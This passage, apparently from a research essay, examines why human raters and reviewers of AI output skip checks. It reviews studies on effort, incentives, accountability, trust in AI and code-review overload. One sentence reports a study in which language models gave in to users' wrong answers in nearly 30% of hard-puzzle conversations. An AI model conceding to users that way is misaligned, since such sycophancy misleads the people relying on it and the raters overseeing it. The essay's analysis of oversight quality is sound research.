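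If verifying a paper costs $10, a wrong paper would do $100 of damage and a correct one is worth $50, then verifying makes sense when the reader's trust in the paper is between 20% and 90%. If verifying costs more than about $33, it is never worthwhile, and the reader should either trust the paper or ignore it. The simple rule for raters leaves out the lower limit because it counts only missed errors. A rater who strongly doubts an answer may mark it down without checking it, and some answers marked down this way will be correct.

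### What suits the rater and what suits the company

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a worker who can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system. A worker who delegates chooses how much effort to put into verifying the output, and redoes the task by hand if they find an error. Workers differ in *execution efficiency* (how little effort they need to do the task by hand) and *verification reliability* (how many errors they detect for a given amount of effort). The worker and the employer each gain when the task succeeds and lose when it fails, but by different amounts, and only part of the worker's effort counts against the employer's payoff.

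In this model, the net benefit of verifying has the same form as the rule above: the probability of an AI error, times the chance of detecting it, times the worker's gain from fixing it, minus the effort of verifying. The worker has to redo the task after finding an error, which reduces the gain. Raters who must justify every low score in writing face a similar deterrent.

The main result is that workers fall into three groups: those who do the task by hand, those who delegate without verifying, and those who delegate and verify. A tiny difference in ability can move a worker from one group to another. Even a worker who knows exactly how reliable the AI is can make the best choice for themselves and still leave the employer worse off than before the AI arrived.

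The default settings in Huang and colleagues' illustration show how this happens. The AI succeeds at 65% of tasks and the worker at 75%. The table gives the payoffs for workers of average efficiency, with 2.5 units deducted for doing the task by hand.

| | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| AI, worker with low verification reliability (0.15) | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| AI, worker with high verification reliability (1.0) | 4.0 | 8.5 |

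The weaker verifier could catch 23% of the AI's errors at full effort, but doesn't verify at all because no amount of effort would be worth it to them. The stronger one catches 58%. Better AI doesn't necessarily help the employer, because more weak verifiers may delegate to it. Overestimating the AI makes the losses more widespread, much as a polished answer does by lowering a rater's *q*.

Raters differ from these workers because someone else has already delegated the task. They only choose between accepting the answer and checking it, and in the basic model verification effort rises gradually from zero at the point where they switch from accepting to checking. Raters' effort may therefore not jump suddenly, unless a partial check is worthless. The conflict of interest still applies to raters. If a missed error in the warfarin answer costs the company $500, the 20-minute check is worth $50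 to the company and 10 cents to the rater.

Huang and colleagues don't test the model, but they show how to fit it to data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got 17 cases completely right alone and 15 with AI help, while the AI alone got 14. With the AI, the clinician took about a third less time, and the fitted model implies that the clinician detected only 9% of the AI's errors. A difference of two cases is far too small to show that the AI made this clinician worse.

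A rater with a long queue also has to decide which answers deserve the effort. In *PA-User*, Zerhoudi (2026) simulated people who could accept, verify or discard answers and had a limited amount of effort that recovered between sessions. They verified 34.5% of the answers, compared with 70.2% when Zerhoudi removed the limit. These results depend on how the simulation was programmed, so they aren't evidence about how often real people verify. The simulation does illustrate that a rater can skip a worthwhile check because they have already used their effort on other answers.

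### Miserly or rational?

A rater can skip the 20-minute check in the example without being a cognitive miser. Someone who never got tired and enjoyed pharmacology would skip it too if their time was worth $30 an hour. A dislike of effort would matter more for the 5-second click, where the gain and the cost are close.

People seem to dislike mental effort in itself. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, had 43 people each choose 500 times between two decks of cards. Each card showed a digit, which people had to judge as odd or even, or as above or below five, depending on its colour. One deck switched between these tasks on 90% of cards and the other on 10%. People chose the easier deck 68% of the time.

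The participants believed the session would last an hour whatever they did, so a wish to leave early doesn't explain why they chose the easier deck. Neither does a wish to avoid mistakes, since the 14 people who made more errors on the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time. Even the 12 people who said they had noticed no difference between the decks chose the easier one 71% of the time.

In another of the experiments, sixteen people judged whether completed subtractions were correct, and half the answers were off by one or two. They could choose between problems that required carrying a digit and easier ones that didn't, and they chose the easier ones 73% of the time. This is good evidence that people prefer easier checks, but it doesn't show that they skip checks, because the experiment didn't let anyone accept an answer unchecked, and each problem took only a second or two.

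Small payments reduced the avoidance. In a game where people filled or cleared a board, unpaid players often stuck with their current strategy after the board changed, even when switching would have let them finish sooner. Players who earned money for each finished game did this less. Ten cents worked no better than one cent, possibly because one cent had already removed most of the effect. (Experiments on pay for longer and duller work give a better idea of what raters would do.)

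Kool and colleagues conclude that people weigh mental effort against rewards. Kool and Botvinick (2014) later treated the decision as a choice between mental labour and leisure. In the rule for raters, this means adding the unpleasantness of a check to *c*. A rater who hates reading pharmacology papers, and so needs more than $10 to spend 20 minutes on them, is both miserly and rational. This matters most for raters who earn an hourly wage and have no quota, because the only drawback of an extra 20 minutes is the effort.

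Economists have a more general theory of the same trade-off, called *rational inattention*. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) reviews this work, which began with Christopher Sims. In the standard version, people choose what to attend to by maximising the expected value of their decision minus a penalty proportional to how much they reduce their uncertainty. They attend more closely when the stakes are higher or they are less sure what they will find, and they make some mistakes because avoiding every one would take more attention than it is worth.

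If people are already confident enough, they do best to pay no attention at all. Maćkowiak and colleagues give the example of an employer deciding whether to hire an applicant who will turn out either somewhat better or somewhat worse than the alternative. With the numbers they use, the employer should stop looking at applications once the chance that the applicant is better rises above roughly 90% or falls below roughly 10%. Similarly, a rater who is already nearly sure whether an answer is good could accept or reject it without reading it.

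Bartoš and colleagues recorded this kind of decision directly in a field experiment described by Maćkowiak and colleagues. The experimenters answered job and apartment advertisements under invented names and included a link to a résumé or personal website. Employers, who reject most applicants, gave less attention to applicants from negatively stereotyped groups, while landlords, who accept most applicants, gave them more attention. In both markets, this made these applicants more likely to be rejected.

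People seem to spend their attention where it is most likely to change the decision. A wish to save effort would not by itself explain why they treat the groups differently, or why the pattern reverses between markets. If raters spend their attention the same way, they will check the answers that look doubtful when most answers are good, and the answers that look promising when most are bad. But raters with false beliefs about which answers need checking will check the wrong ones, as when a rater wrongly thinks that fluent answers are safe.

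Other evidence fits the theory less well. Investors log in to their accounts less often after the market falls, and people check their bank balances more when they expect good news. Neither pattern looks like an efficient search for useful information. A rater who has already written a glowing review might similarly avoid opening the sources because they could contradict it.

The standard theory also assumes that people can acquire information in whatever form and quantity they want. Maćkowiak and colleagues contrast this with Sims's example of an oil prospector, who has to pay for a whole test well to learn anything. Reading an answer fits the assumption better, because a rater can skim one paragraph and study another. Finding a paper and the relevant passage in it is closer to drilling the well, so the simple rule is probably the better guide there.

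### How to tell the difference

Researchers can call every skipped check rational if they are free to assume any level of unpleasantness for checking. Kool and colleagues address a similar worry about their own theory. They point out that it makes a definite prediction when two tasks offer equal rewards, which is that people will choose the less demanding one. Studies of raters need equally definite predictions.

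Raters who miss the errors that are hardest to check may be saving effort, or they may be unable to do the check. The same problem arises with language models. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, found that models gave in to a user's wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about well-known facts but in 29.7% of those about puzzles that took many clues to check. Most of the concessions on puzzles came on ones the models couldn't reliably solve. An experiment on raters would therefore have to confirm first that they can do the check when someone requires it.

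Experimenters could next offer raters two checks that take a minute each and are equally likely to expose an error, one routine and the other mentally demanding. If raters skip the demanding check more often, they are avoiding effort and not just saving time. The experimenters could then estimate how much extra pay makes up for the effort and use that figure to predict what the same raters will do on a different task. If the prediction holds, the raters are weighing effort against reward, even if they dislike effort a great deal. If many raters still skip a check that takes seconds and is worth several times what would compensate them for the time and effort, they are cognitive misers in the stronger sense, and take the shortcut without weighing it up.

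The experimenters would also need to ask raters how likely they think an error is. A rater who believes the error rate is 5% when it is actually 20% might skip a check that is worth the effort at 20% but not at 5%. That decision is reasonable given the rater's false belief. The experimenters can test this explanation by telling raters the true rate and seeing whether they start checking.

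## How stakes, pay and accountability change effort

Telling raters how often answers are wrong helps them judge how useful a check is, but they also need a reason to care about catching errors. The reason could be that they or someone close to them will act on the answer, or it could be money, the risk of an audit, or having to explain a score to somebody. Some people also enjoy thinking hard. All of these can motivate raters, but not all of them make ratings more accurate.

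The persuasion experiments mostly raised participants' motivation by giving their judgments personal consequences. Chaiken and Ledgerwood trace this method to Shelley Taylor's dissertation, which Chaiken came across in 1975. Taylor showed women photographs of three men and gave some of the women false physiological readings that suggested a strong preference for one man. Women who expected no further contact rated the men's attractiveness in line with the readings. The readings had no effect on women who thought they might meet one of the men in a few weeks, and these women also looked at the photographs for longer.

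A rater who scores the warfarin answer usually doesn't take warfarin, so a wrong score doesn't put the rater's own health at risk. Pay can even discourage accuracy. At $1 per rating, a rater who only reads such answers earns $30 an hour, while one who checks every source earns less than $3. The more these raters want the money, the more reason they have to skip checking. An hourly wage removes the penalty for checking but doesn't reward accuracy. Findings about involvement are therefore weak evidence of what happens when a company simply pays more per rating. To reward accuracy, the company has to tie a bonus or penalty to whether the rating is right.

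### What a month's income buys

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases* (2023), tested the effect of such a bonus by giving reasoning problems to 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions for a flat fee, then two of a different kind, with a bonus if they correctly answered one of them, picked at random. The bonus was 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) in some sessions, a standard amount for a laboratory experiment, and 13,000 shillings (about $130) in others, slightly more than the students' median monthly income.

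The problems all had correct answers and well-known traps. In one cognitive reflection puzzle, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10, but it costs 5. One base-rate problem was to estimate how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer, given that the disease is rare. In the card task, students had to turn over only the cards that could help show whether a rule was false.

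| Problem | Time with $1.30 bonus | Time with $130 bonus | Correct with $1.30 bonus | Correct with $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection puzzles | 157 s | 213 s | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, as probabilities | 303 s | 445 s | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, as counts with a diagram | 369 s | 560 s | 25% | 33% |
| Card task, abstract | 175 s | 227 s | 19% | 14% |
| Card task, about checking ages in a bar | 106 s | 135 s | 59% | 62% |

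Students spent an average of 39% longer per question across all the tasks for the larger bonus, but they did significantly better only on the puzzles. A sixth task measured how far an arbitrary number shifted students' estimates toward it, and the larger bonus didn't reduce that shift either. Students spent almost the same time per question for the $1.30 bonus as for the flat fee, though that comparison is weaker because the flat-fee questions always came first. Sixty-eight researchers and graduate-level students who forecast the results expected performance to improve by about 25% at each step up in pay.

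Enke and colleagues suggest that many of these problems require looking at them the right way, which people can't easily do just by trying harder. The puzzles are an exception because the tempting answer is easy to disprove. If the ball costs 10 shillings, the bat costs 110 and the total is 120, not the stated 110.

The card task is the closest to rating, since people have to choose which checks could expose a false claim. On the abstract version, most students picked the wrong cards, often including ones that could never have broken the rule, and a reward worth a month's income didn't improve their choices. A motivated rater could make the same mistake with the warfarin answer by confirming that all six papers exist but never checking whether the answer left out a common medicine.

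The students also stopped surprisingly early given how much they could gain, and none used all the time available. Each extra minute on a question was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the chance of getting it right. Because $130 depended on one of two questions, a percentage point was worth about 65 cents. A student earning $120 for a 160-hour month makes just over 1 cent a minute. If the extra minutes caused the improvement, it would have paid to keep going.

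Participants may have stopped thinking because they believed they were already right. Their average confidence on the puzzles was 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7, although most answers were wrong. In the HSM's terms, a wrong intuition had closed the confidence gap, and a higher sufficiency threshold can't reopen it much when confidence is already near the top of the scale. Enke and colleagues couldn't separate this explanation from a dislike of effort or a belief that more thinking wouldn't help.

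Ho, Slivkins, Suri and Vaughan (*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, 2015) found that bonuses for good work improved the quality of online piecework only when they were large enough for workers to notice, and only on tasks where more effort produces better work. Aaron Shaw, Horton and Chen (*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, 2011) compared many social and financial incentives for people classifying online content. Most had weak effects, but workers became more accurate when money was combined with a request to think about how their peers would answer. Beck and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues found no clear benefit from a bonus for people reviewing AI output.

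Raters can do much of the work of checking the warfarin answer better if they try harder. Comparing a dose with the one in a cited paper takes patience more than insight, provided the rater can read the paper. A large enough bonus might therefore improve accuracy more on this task than it did in Nairobi, although participants in that experiment had nothing to look up.

### Advice from an unreliable assistant

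The experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) come closer to the rater's situation, because participants could see an AI system's answer before giving their own. Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people, including a small supplementary online sample. Participants worked on seven puzzles similar to the bat-and-ball problem and could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for each one. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation.

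In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the assistant and 238 had access to it. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. After consulting it, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that people solved in each experiment.

| Condition | Without assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
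|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 47% | 80% | 20% |
| Study 2, 30-second limit | 33% | 71% | 12% |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

The assistant columns for Study 2 cover only people who consulted the assistant at least twice, so the swings are larger there. For Studies 1 and 3, they cover everyone with access, including people who didn't consult it on a given puzzle.

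In Study 1, access to the assistant also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although the assistant was wrong about half the time. People who happened to receive more wrong advice weren't significantly less confident. Confidence gained this way would remove the doubt that might otherwise have led a rater to check.

Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". The 80% figure probably overstates how often this happens. The assistant's wrong answers were ones that people find tempting even without advice, and people without an assistant missed more than half of the puzzles. Some of those who gave the assistant's wrong answer would have given it alone, and others may have thought about it and found it convincing. The drop from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm from bad advice.

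The 30-second limit lowered accuracy by about as much with the assistant as without it, and people didn't consult the assistant more often when hurried. Regular users who received correct advice did better in 30 seconds than people working alone without a limit, which helps explain why relying on an assistant appeals to somebody with a long queue. When the advice was wrong, they solved only one puzzle in eight.

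In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for every correct answer. They also learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. After consulting the assistant, they rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the group that received neither bonus nor feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become better at judging the advice, not just more suspicious of it.

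But wrong advice still lowered accuracy a lot. People with the bonus and feedback solved 64% of puzzles alone and 46% when the assistant was wrong, a gap of about 19 points. Without the bonus and feedback, the gap was about 12 points. These comparisons are rough because each person solved only one puzzle alone, but the bonus and feedback seem mostly to have made people better at the puzzles, with no sign that they made people less vulnerable to wrong advice relative to what they could do unaided.

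The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback was responsible. People who follow the assistant and immediately see that its answer was wrong learn that it is unreliable. In the rule for raters, this raises *q*, the estimated chance of an error, while the bonus raises *B*, the gain from catching it. Feedback could also have improved performance without the assistant, by teaching people that the obvious answer tends to be wrong. It is doubtful that 20 cents and a lottery ticket caused most of the improvement, because a hundredfold increase in the bonus in Nairobi added only 10 points on similar puzzles. An experiment that gave some people only the bonus and others only the feedback would separate the two effects.

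Raters rarely get this kind of immediate feedback. The company usually asks for a rating because it doesn't know whether the answer is right, so it can give immediate feedback only on answers it has already checked or deliberately added errors to.

The puzzles also take much less time to check than the warfarin answer. Adding up the price of the bat and the ball takes about 5 seconds, or 4 cents of a rater's time. If the assistant is wrong half the time and the check always exposes the error, a 20-cent bonus makes the check worth 10 cents. People with the bonus still accepted wrong advice 58% of the time when they had asked for it. That could be miserliness in the strong sense, but they may also have felt sure of the answer, or not realised how easily they could test it.

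### People who like to think

Shaw and Nave also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking. In the first experiment, people who scored higher consulted the assistant less and did better when it was wrong. But once they had consulted it, they weren't reliably less likely to follow its wrong advice. This matters for rating because raters have to see the AI's answer.

In the data from all three experiments, among people who consulted the assistant and received wrong advice, each additional standard deviation of need for cognition was associated with about half the odds of following that advice instead of solving the puzzle. Trust in AI had a stronger association, as each additional standard deviation went with odds about four times as large. Both are correlations, and need for cognition has a weak replication record in persuasion research, which is a reason for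 caution. A company choosing raters might learn more by asking how far they trust AI than by asking whether they enjoy thinking, but applicants want the job and can guess the preferred answer.

### Having to explain a judgement

Psychologists use *accountability* for the expectation that one may have to justify a judgement to others. Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, found that accountability can reduce biases, leave them unchanged or make them worse. Only special kinds of accountability lead to more careful and self-critical thinking. These work best when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and asks how they reached their judgement. It also helps if the audience has a legitimate reason to ask and people don't know its views.

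An experiment in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) shows why timing and audience matter. The researchers asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants were anonymous. Others expected to justify their views to another participant. The researchers described this person as liberal, described them as conservative, or gave no description. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before stating their opinions, and the other half afterwards.

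Coders scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A score of 1 meant seeing only one side of an issue, and 3 meant recognising different sides without connecting them.

| Audience | Thoughts written before the opinion | Thoughts written after the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| None (anonymous) | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

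People thought in the most complex way when they had not yet stated an opinion and didn't know the audience's views. Tetlock and colleagues call this *preemptive self-criticism*, which means looking for objections before others can raise them. People who knew the audience's views moved their opinions toward them, provided they had written down their thoughts first. Among people who had already stated an opinion, accountability made thinking simpler, because they used the time to defend what they had said. The effects on complexity are clear but modest, and the experiment doesn't show that self-critical people were more often right, because political opinions have no agreed correct answers.

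Many rating forms ask for a score and then a written explanation. If the finding carries over, raters will mostly use the explanation to justify a score they have already settled on. Asking them for the strongest objection to the answer before they score it would come closer to the condition that worked. Even then, a rater could write a thoughtful objection to the warfarin answer without opening a paper.

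The HSM attributes the less useful reactions to separate motives. Chaiken and Ledgerwood explain that the theory at first assumed people want accuracy and later added two other motives. *Defence motivation* is the wish to protect a position one already holds, and *impression motivation* is the wish to express views that others will accept. Either can lead people to use quick rules or to think hard, but the thinking is selective, even though people usually believe they are being open-minded. If a reviewer challenges a rater who has praised the warfarin answer, the rater might study the sources closely for passages that support the praise.

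People who want to make a good impression with little effort can agree with their audience if they know its views. If they don't, they can give a moderate judgement, which keeps any disagreement small. A rater who doesn't know what the reviewer wants may therefore give the warfarin answer 3 out of 5. That score is not much use for an answer that is either safe to follow or unsafe, even though it looks carefully considered.

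Conforming to an audience can take effort, however. Tetlock and colleagues had expected people to shift toward the audience's view automatically, whether or not they had time to think, but found the shift only in people who had first written down their thoughts. This suggests that these people had worked out how the audience saw the issue. *Do the Right Thing*, which studied advertising professionals rather than students, found in a simulated meeting that accountability can also lead professionals to emphasise what is acceptable to the people they answer to over what is most accurate.

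### Answering for the work or for the result

A company can hold raters accountable for how they worked, which researchers call *process accountability*, or for whether their ratings were right, which is *outcome accountability*. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that laboratory studies mostly favour process accountability. It tends to produce better-calibrated probability estimates and a more thorough search for information, perhaps because people feel safe as long as they use a defensible method.

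Patil and colleagues doubt that this advantage would carry over to the workplace. Participants in those studies usually didn't know which methods their evaluators preferred, so they had to think about what they could defend. Organisations generally tell employees what good procedure looks like, and employees can then follow it for show. If a company requires raters to open every source, a rater can open six tabs and close them without reading, and the software will still log six opened sources. Such a log would have been fairly good evidence of checking before the rule, but it is weaker evidence afterwards.

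Outcome accountability avoids this problem, but the company must know the right answer for at least a sample of ratings. People can also game it. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers delivered steady growth by adjusting the timing of shipments and prepaying for services, at a cost to the company. Raters who can choose their tasks could improve their accuracy scores by picking answers that are easy to rate.

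Penalties may also change which mistakes people make without reducing the total. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this with analysts who are equally good at recognising countries that are developing nuclear weapons but need different amounts of evidence to raise the alarm. The analyst who needs less evidence misses fewer weapons programmes but accuses more innocent countries. Suppose a rater has doubts about 40 of 100 answers, and 15 of those 40 are wrong. If the company punishes only missed errors, the rater can mark down all 40 without checking any. This catches the 15 errors but rejects 25 correct answers, and an audit that counted only missed errors would record an improvement.

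### Scoring raters by agreement

A company that doesn't know the right answers may score raters by how often they agree with one another. The other raters then become the audience, and each rater has to predict their answers.

Suppose the warfarin answer misreports one of its papers, and the company pays a $1 bonus for matching the majority of three other raters. If each of the three has a 20% chance of finding the error, a rater who accepts the answer matches the majority about 90% of the time, while one who reports the error matches it about 10% of the time. Finding the error takes 20 minutes, which costs $10 of the rater's time, and reporting it lowers the expected bonus by about 80 cents. A rater who finds the error by luck avoids the $10 cost but can still expect to earn more by not reporting it.

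If each of the other raters had an 80% chance of finding the error, the figures would reverse and a rater would earn more by reporting it. Paying for agreement therefore rewards raters for reporting an error when most others catch it, but penalizes them when most others miss it. This may be why asking workers to think about their peers helped in Shaw, Horton and Chen's experiment, if the features they had to classify were visible to anyone who looked carefully. Raters can see that the paper was misreported only if they open it, and a rater who expects the others to skip it has a reason to skip it too.

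## How knowledge and time limit what raters can check

Many raters could miss errors even with the right incentives. Suppose the company audits every rating of the warfarin answer, and raters lose money for each missed error and gain nothing by agreeing with one another. One rater still can't follow a pharmacology paper, and another has eight minutes for a check that takes 20. A rater who answers messages between paragraphs may lose track of the argument, and one without a library subscription can read only the abstracts. In the ELM, all of these raters lack ability, and the model predicts that they will rely on cues however much they want to be right.

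In the cost-benefit rule for raters, missing knowledge lowers *d*, the chance that a check reveals an error if there is one. A rater who opens the right paper but can't tell whether its results contradict the answer has a *d* close to zero, so no realistic bonus would make the check worthwhile. Lacking a subscription raises *c*, the cost of the check. If each paper costs $40 to read, checking all six costs an extra $240, which the company can solve by paying for access. If the check takes longer than the deadline allows, the rater can't complete it, however much the company pays.

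Raters may not notice that they lack the ability to check a response properly. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo describe motivation as affecting scrutiny through fairly conscious intentions, whereas distraction or lack of knowledge can change it unintentionally. A rater who decides to skip a source knows they skipped it, but a distracted rater may feel as sure of the score as someone who followed every step.

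### When people cannot follow the message

In the standard experiment on ability, reported in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*, Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) had students listen to a case for raising tuition at their university by 20% while recording where on a screen an X appeared. The X appeared up to 20 times a minute, which was enough to interrupt the students' thinking but still let them follow the message. The more the task distracted them, the more they agreed with weak arguments and the less they agreed with strong ones.

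Distraction seems to have interrupted the students' thinking, giving them less chance to object to weak arguments or see the merit of strong ones. Divided attention therefore made them worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones, rather than easier to persuade in general. If the same happens in rating, a distracted rater will score poor answers too high and good ones too low, and the company couldn't correct for this by lowering all of that rater's scores.

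Researchers can't easily change how much people know in an hour, so Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, varied the difficulty of the message instead. They paid 54 adults from the Princeton area to act as jurors and watch an hour-long video of a civil trial. The plaintiff blamed his cancer on exposure at work to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, and a biochemist testified for him. The biochemist presented his findings either in technical terms such as "hepatomegaly" or in everyday words, and four graduate students in molecular biology judged the two versions equivalent in content. He also had either degrees from prestigious universities and 45 published articles on cancer, or degrees from obscure institutions and far fewer publications. The defence expert always used technical language and had prestigious credentials.

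Each juror gave a verdict without discussion and estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that PCBs had caused the illness.

| Plaintiff's expert | Mean probability that PCBs were the cause | Verdicts for the plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| Technical testimony, prestigious credentials | 95.9 | 91% |
| Technical testimony, modest credentials | 49.2 | 64% |
| Plain testimony, prestigious credentials | 52.8 | 64% |
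| Plain testimony, modest credentials | 69.6 | 83% |

Credentials made a large difference when the testimony was technical. When it was plain, the expert with modest credentials did somewhat better, but the difference was not significant.

The verdicts alone are weak evidence. The 91% and 64% for technical testimony are about 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16. Cooper and colleagues report p = .001 for this difference, but Fisher's exact test on those counts gives a two-sided p of about .18. The probability estimates are better evidence because they show a clear interaction between credentials and complexity (F(1, 53) = 12.99, p < .001).

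Cooper and colleagues assumed that the jurors were motivated and concluded that technical language had kept them from scrutinizing the testimony. But the jurors answered about seven of ten factual questions correctly, and their scores didn't differ between the technical and plain versions. They may have remembered testimony they couldn't evaluate, or the test may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

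A failure to understand also doesn't explain why the prestigious expert was much more convincing in technical language than in plain language. One explanation Cooper and colleagues consider is that impressive language and credentials worked together as cues. By analogy, an answer about warfarin full of technical terms and citations to leading journals could score higher than a plain answer with the same content, even when raters try hard to be fair.

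### Errors people find and errors they miss

Neither experiment counted mistakes, because opinions about tuition had no right answer and the trial was fictitious. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) did count them in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 online workers to review greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating the kinds of errors that language models make on this task.

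Each person saw ten tables, each with one figure to accept or reject. The tables listed emissions by year and by "scope". Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers other emissions along its supply chain. Every screen showed the rules for a valid figure at the bottom. For example, the figure had to cover the whole company and be an absolute amount.

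Participants caught 82% of the errors where the figure was mistyped, for instance with two digits swapped, and about 77% of those where it came from the wrong cell and so belonged to another year or scope. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules. Another table, from BlackBerry, came with a correct figure, but only 21% of participants accepted it, because recognising it as correct required knowing two different ways to account for purchased electricity. Lack of knowledge led people to reject a right answer as well as to accept wrong ones.

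Half the participants could win a 75p bonus on top of their £1.95 fee if they finished in the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy or on either kind of mistake. Beck and colleagues suggest that people were already doing their best and were limited by the difficulty of the task. They point out that accuracy varied a lot from table to table, which it wouldn't have if people were clicking through without looking, and that some participants wrote to say they enjoyed the work.

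This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Someone who matched the figure against the table without thinking about the rules would also catch swapped digits and miss the harder errors. The cost-benefit rule predicts the same pattern for people who have the ability but want to save effort. The bonus was also a weak test of motivation, since it was worth only 7.5p to someone with an average chance of winning it. Beck and colleagues partly acknowledge this, saying that the bonus may have been too low or seemed out of reach.

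The timing data are also inconclusive. Before adjusting for other differences between participants, total time had almost no correlation with accuracy (r < 0.04). After adjustment, participants who took longer were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. Participants spent about the same time on incorrect figures as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds), so the errors don't seem to have made them stop and look again.

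Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a figure. Half the participants only had to mark it as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the correct value. The second group rejected fewer figures and missed more errors, as one would expect of people avoiding work. But they wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% (p = .028). In the regression, which adjusts for participants' characteristics, having to enter the correct value made no difference to accuracy.

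The requirement changed which mistakes people made but didn't make them worse at the task overall. Some people probably accepted doubtful figures to avoid the extra work. Others may have looked for the correct value, which they would not otherwise have done, and withdrawn their objection when they found it was the one on the screen.

Whether a company benefits from this trade depends on how common errors are and how much harm they do. Suppose the requirement lowers the share of errors that raters catch from 60% to 56%, and the share of correct answers they reject from 30% to 22%. (These numbers are invented, because Beck and colleagues show the changes only in a chart.) Among 1,000 answers of which 50 are wrong, raters miss two more errors and reject 76 fewer correct answers. The company gains unless missing an error does more than 38 times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer, which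 it might for medical answers.

Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong made no difference to how people judged the other seven, which were the only ones that counted towards their accuracy. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those who viewed it more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate. Beck and colleagues call this attitude the strongest predictor of performance. The finding is a correlation, but it agrees with what Shaw and Nave found about trust in AI on puzzles.

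### When there is twice as much to review

A rater who can check one answer well may not have time to check 60 in a day. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy. At work, time pressure more often comes from the number of answers to check than from a limit on each one.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The company measured output in *pull requests*, proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they enter the product. By April 2026 the average developer was producing 44 a month, up from 21. Total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

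| Share of pull requests that received | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Since the total more than tripled, these shares imply that about nine times as many pull requests went through without any human review. The number with a human comment still rose by about two thirds, mostly because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, and silently approved about twice as many as before. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review and to have handled the rest of the load by approving without comment. A reviewer can read code closely and find nothing to say, but close reading is unlikely to have doubled while comments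 stayed flat.

Reviewers gave AI-written code no less scrutiny than other code. He et al. compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to approval or rejection. The slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human comment took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the increase. Human reviews got no faster, and the company kept up by letting more changes skip them.

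The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly even though there was less human review. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier number, but pull requests per developer rose to about 1.8 times.

One possible reason is that the automated reviewers caught the faults that people used to catch. Another is that human reviewers never caught many faults of the kind that lead to a revert. He and colleagues also warn that growing volume dilutes the share of changes that are reverted, because many harmless changes can hide a rise in harmful ones. They add that reverts don't count defects nobody has noticed, or code that works but will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier number, growing faster than other work. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones, but developers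 were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly but that slower damage remains possible.

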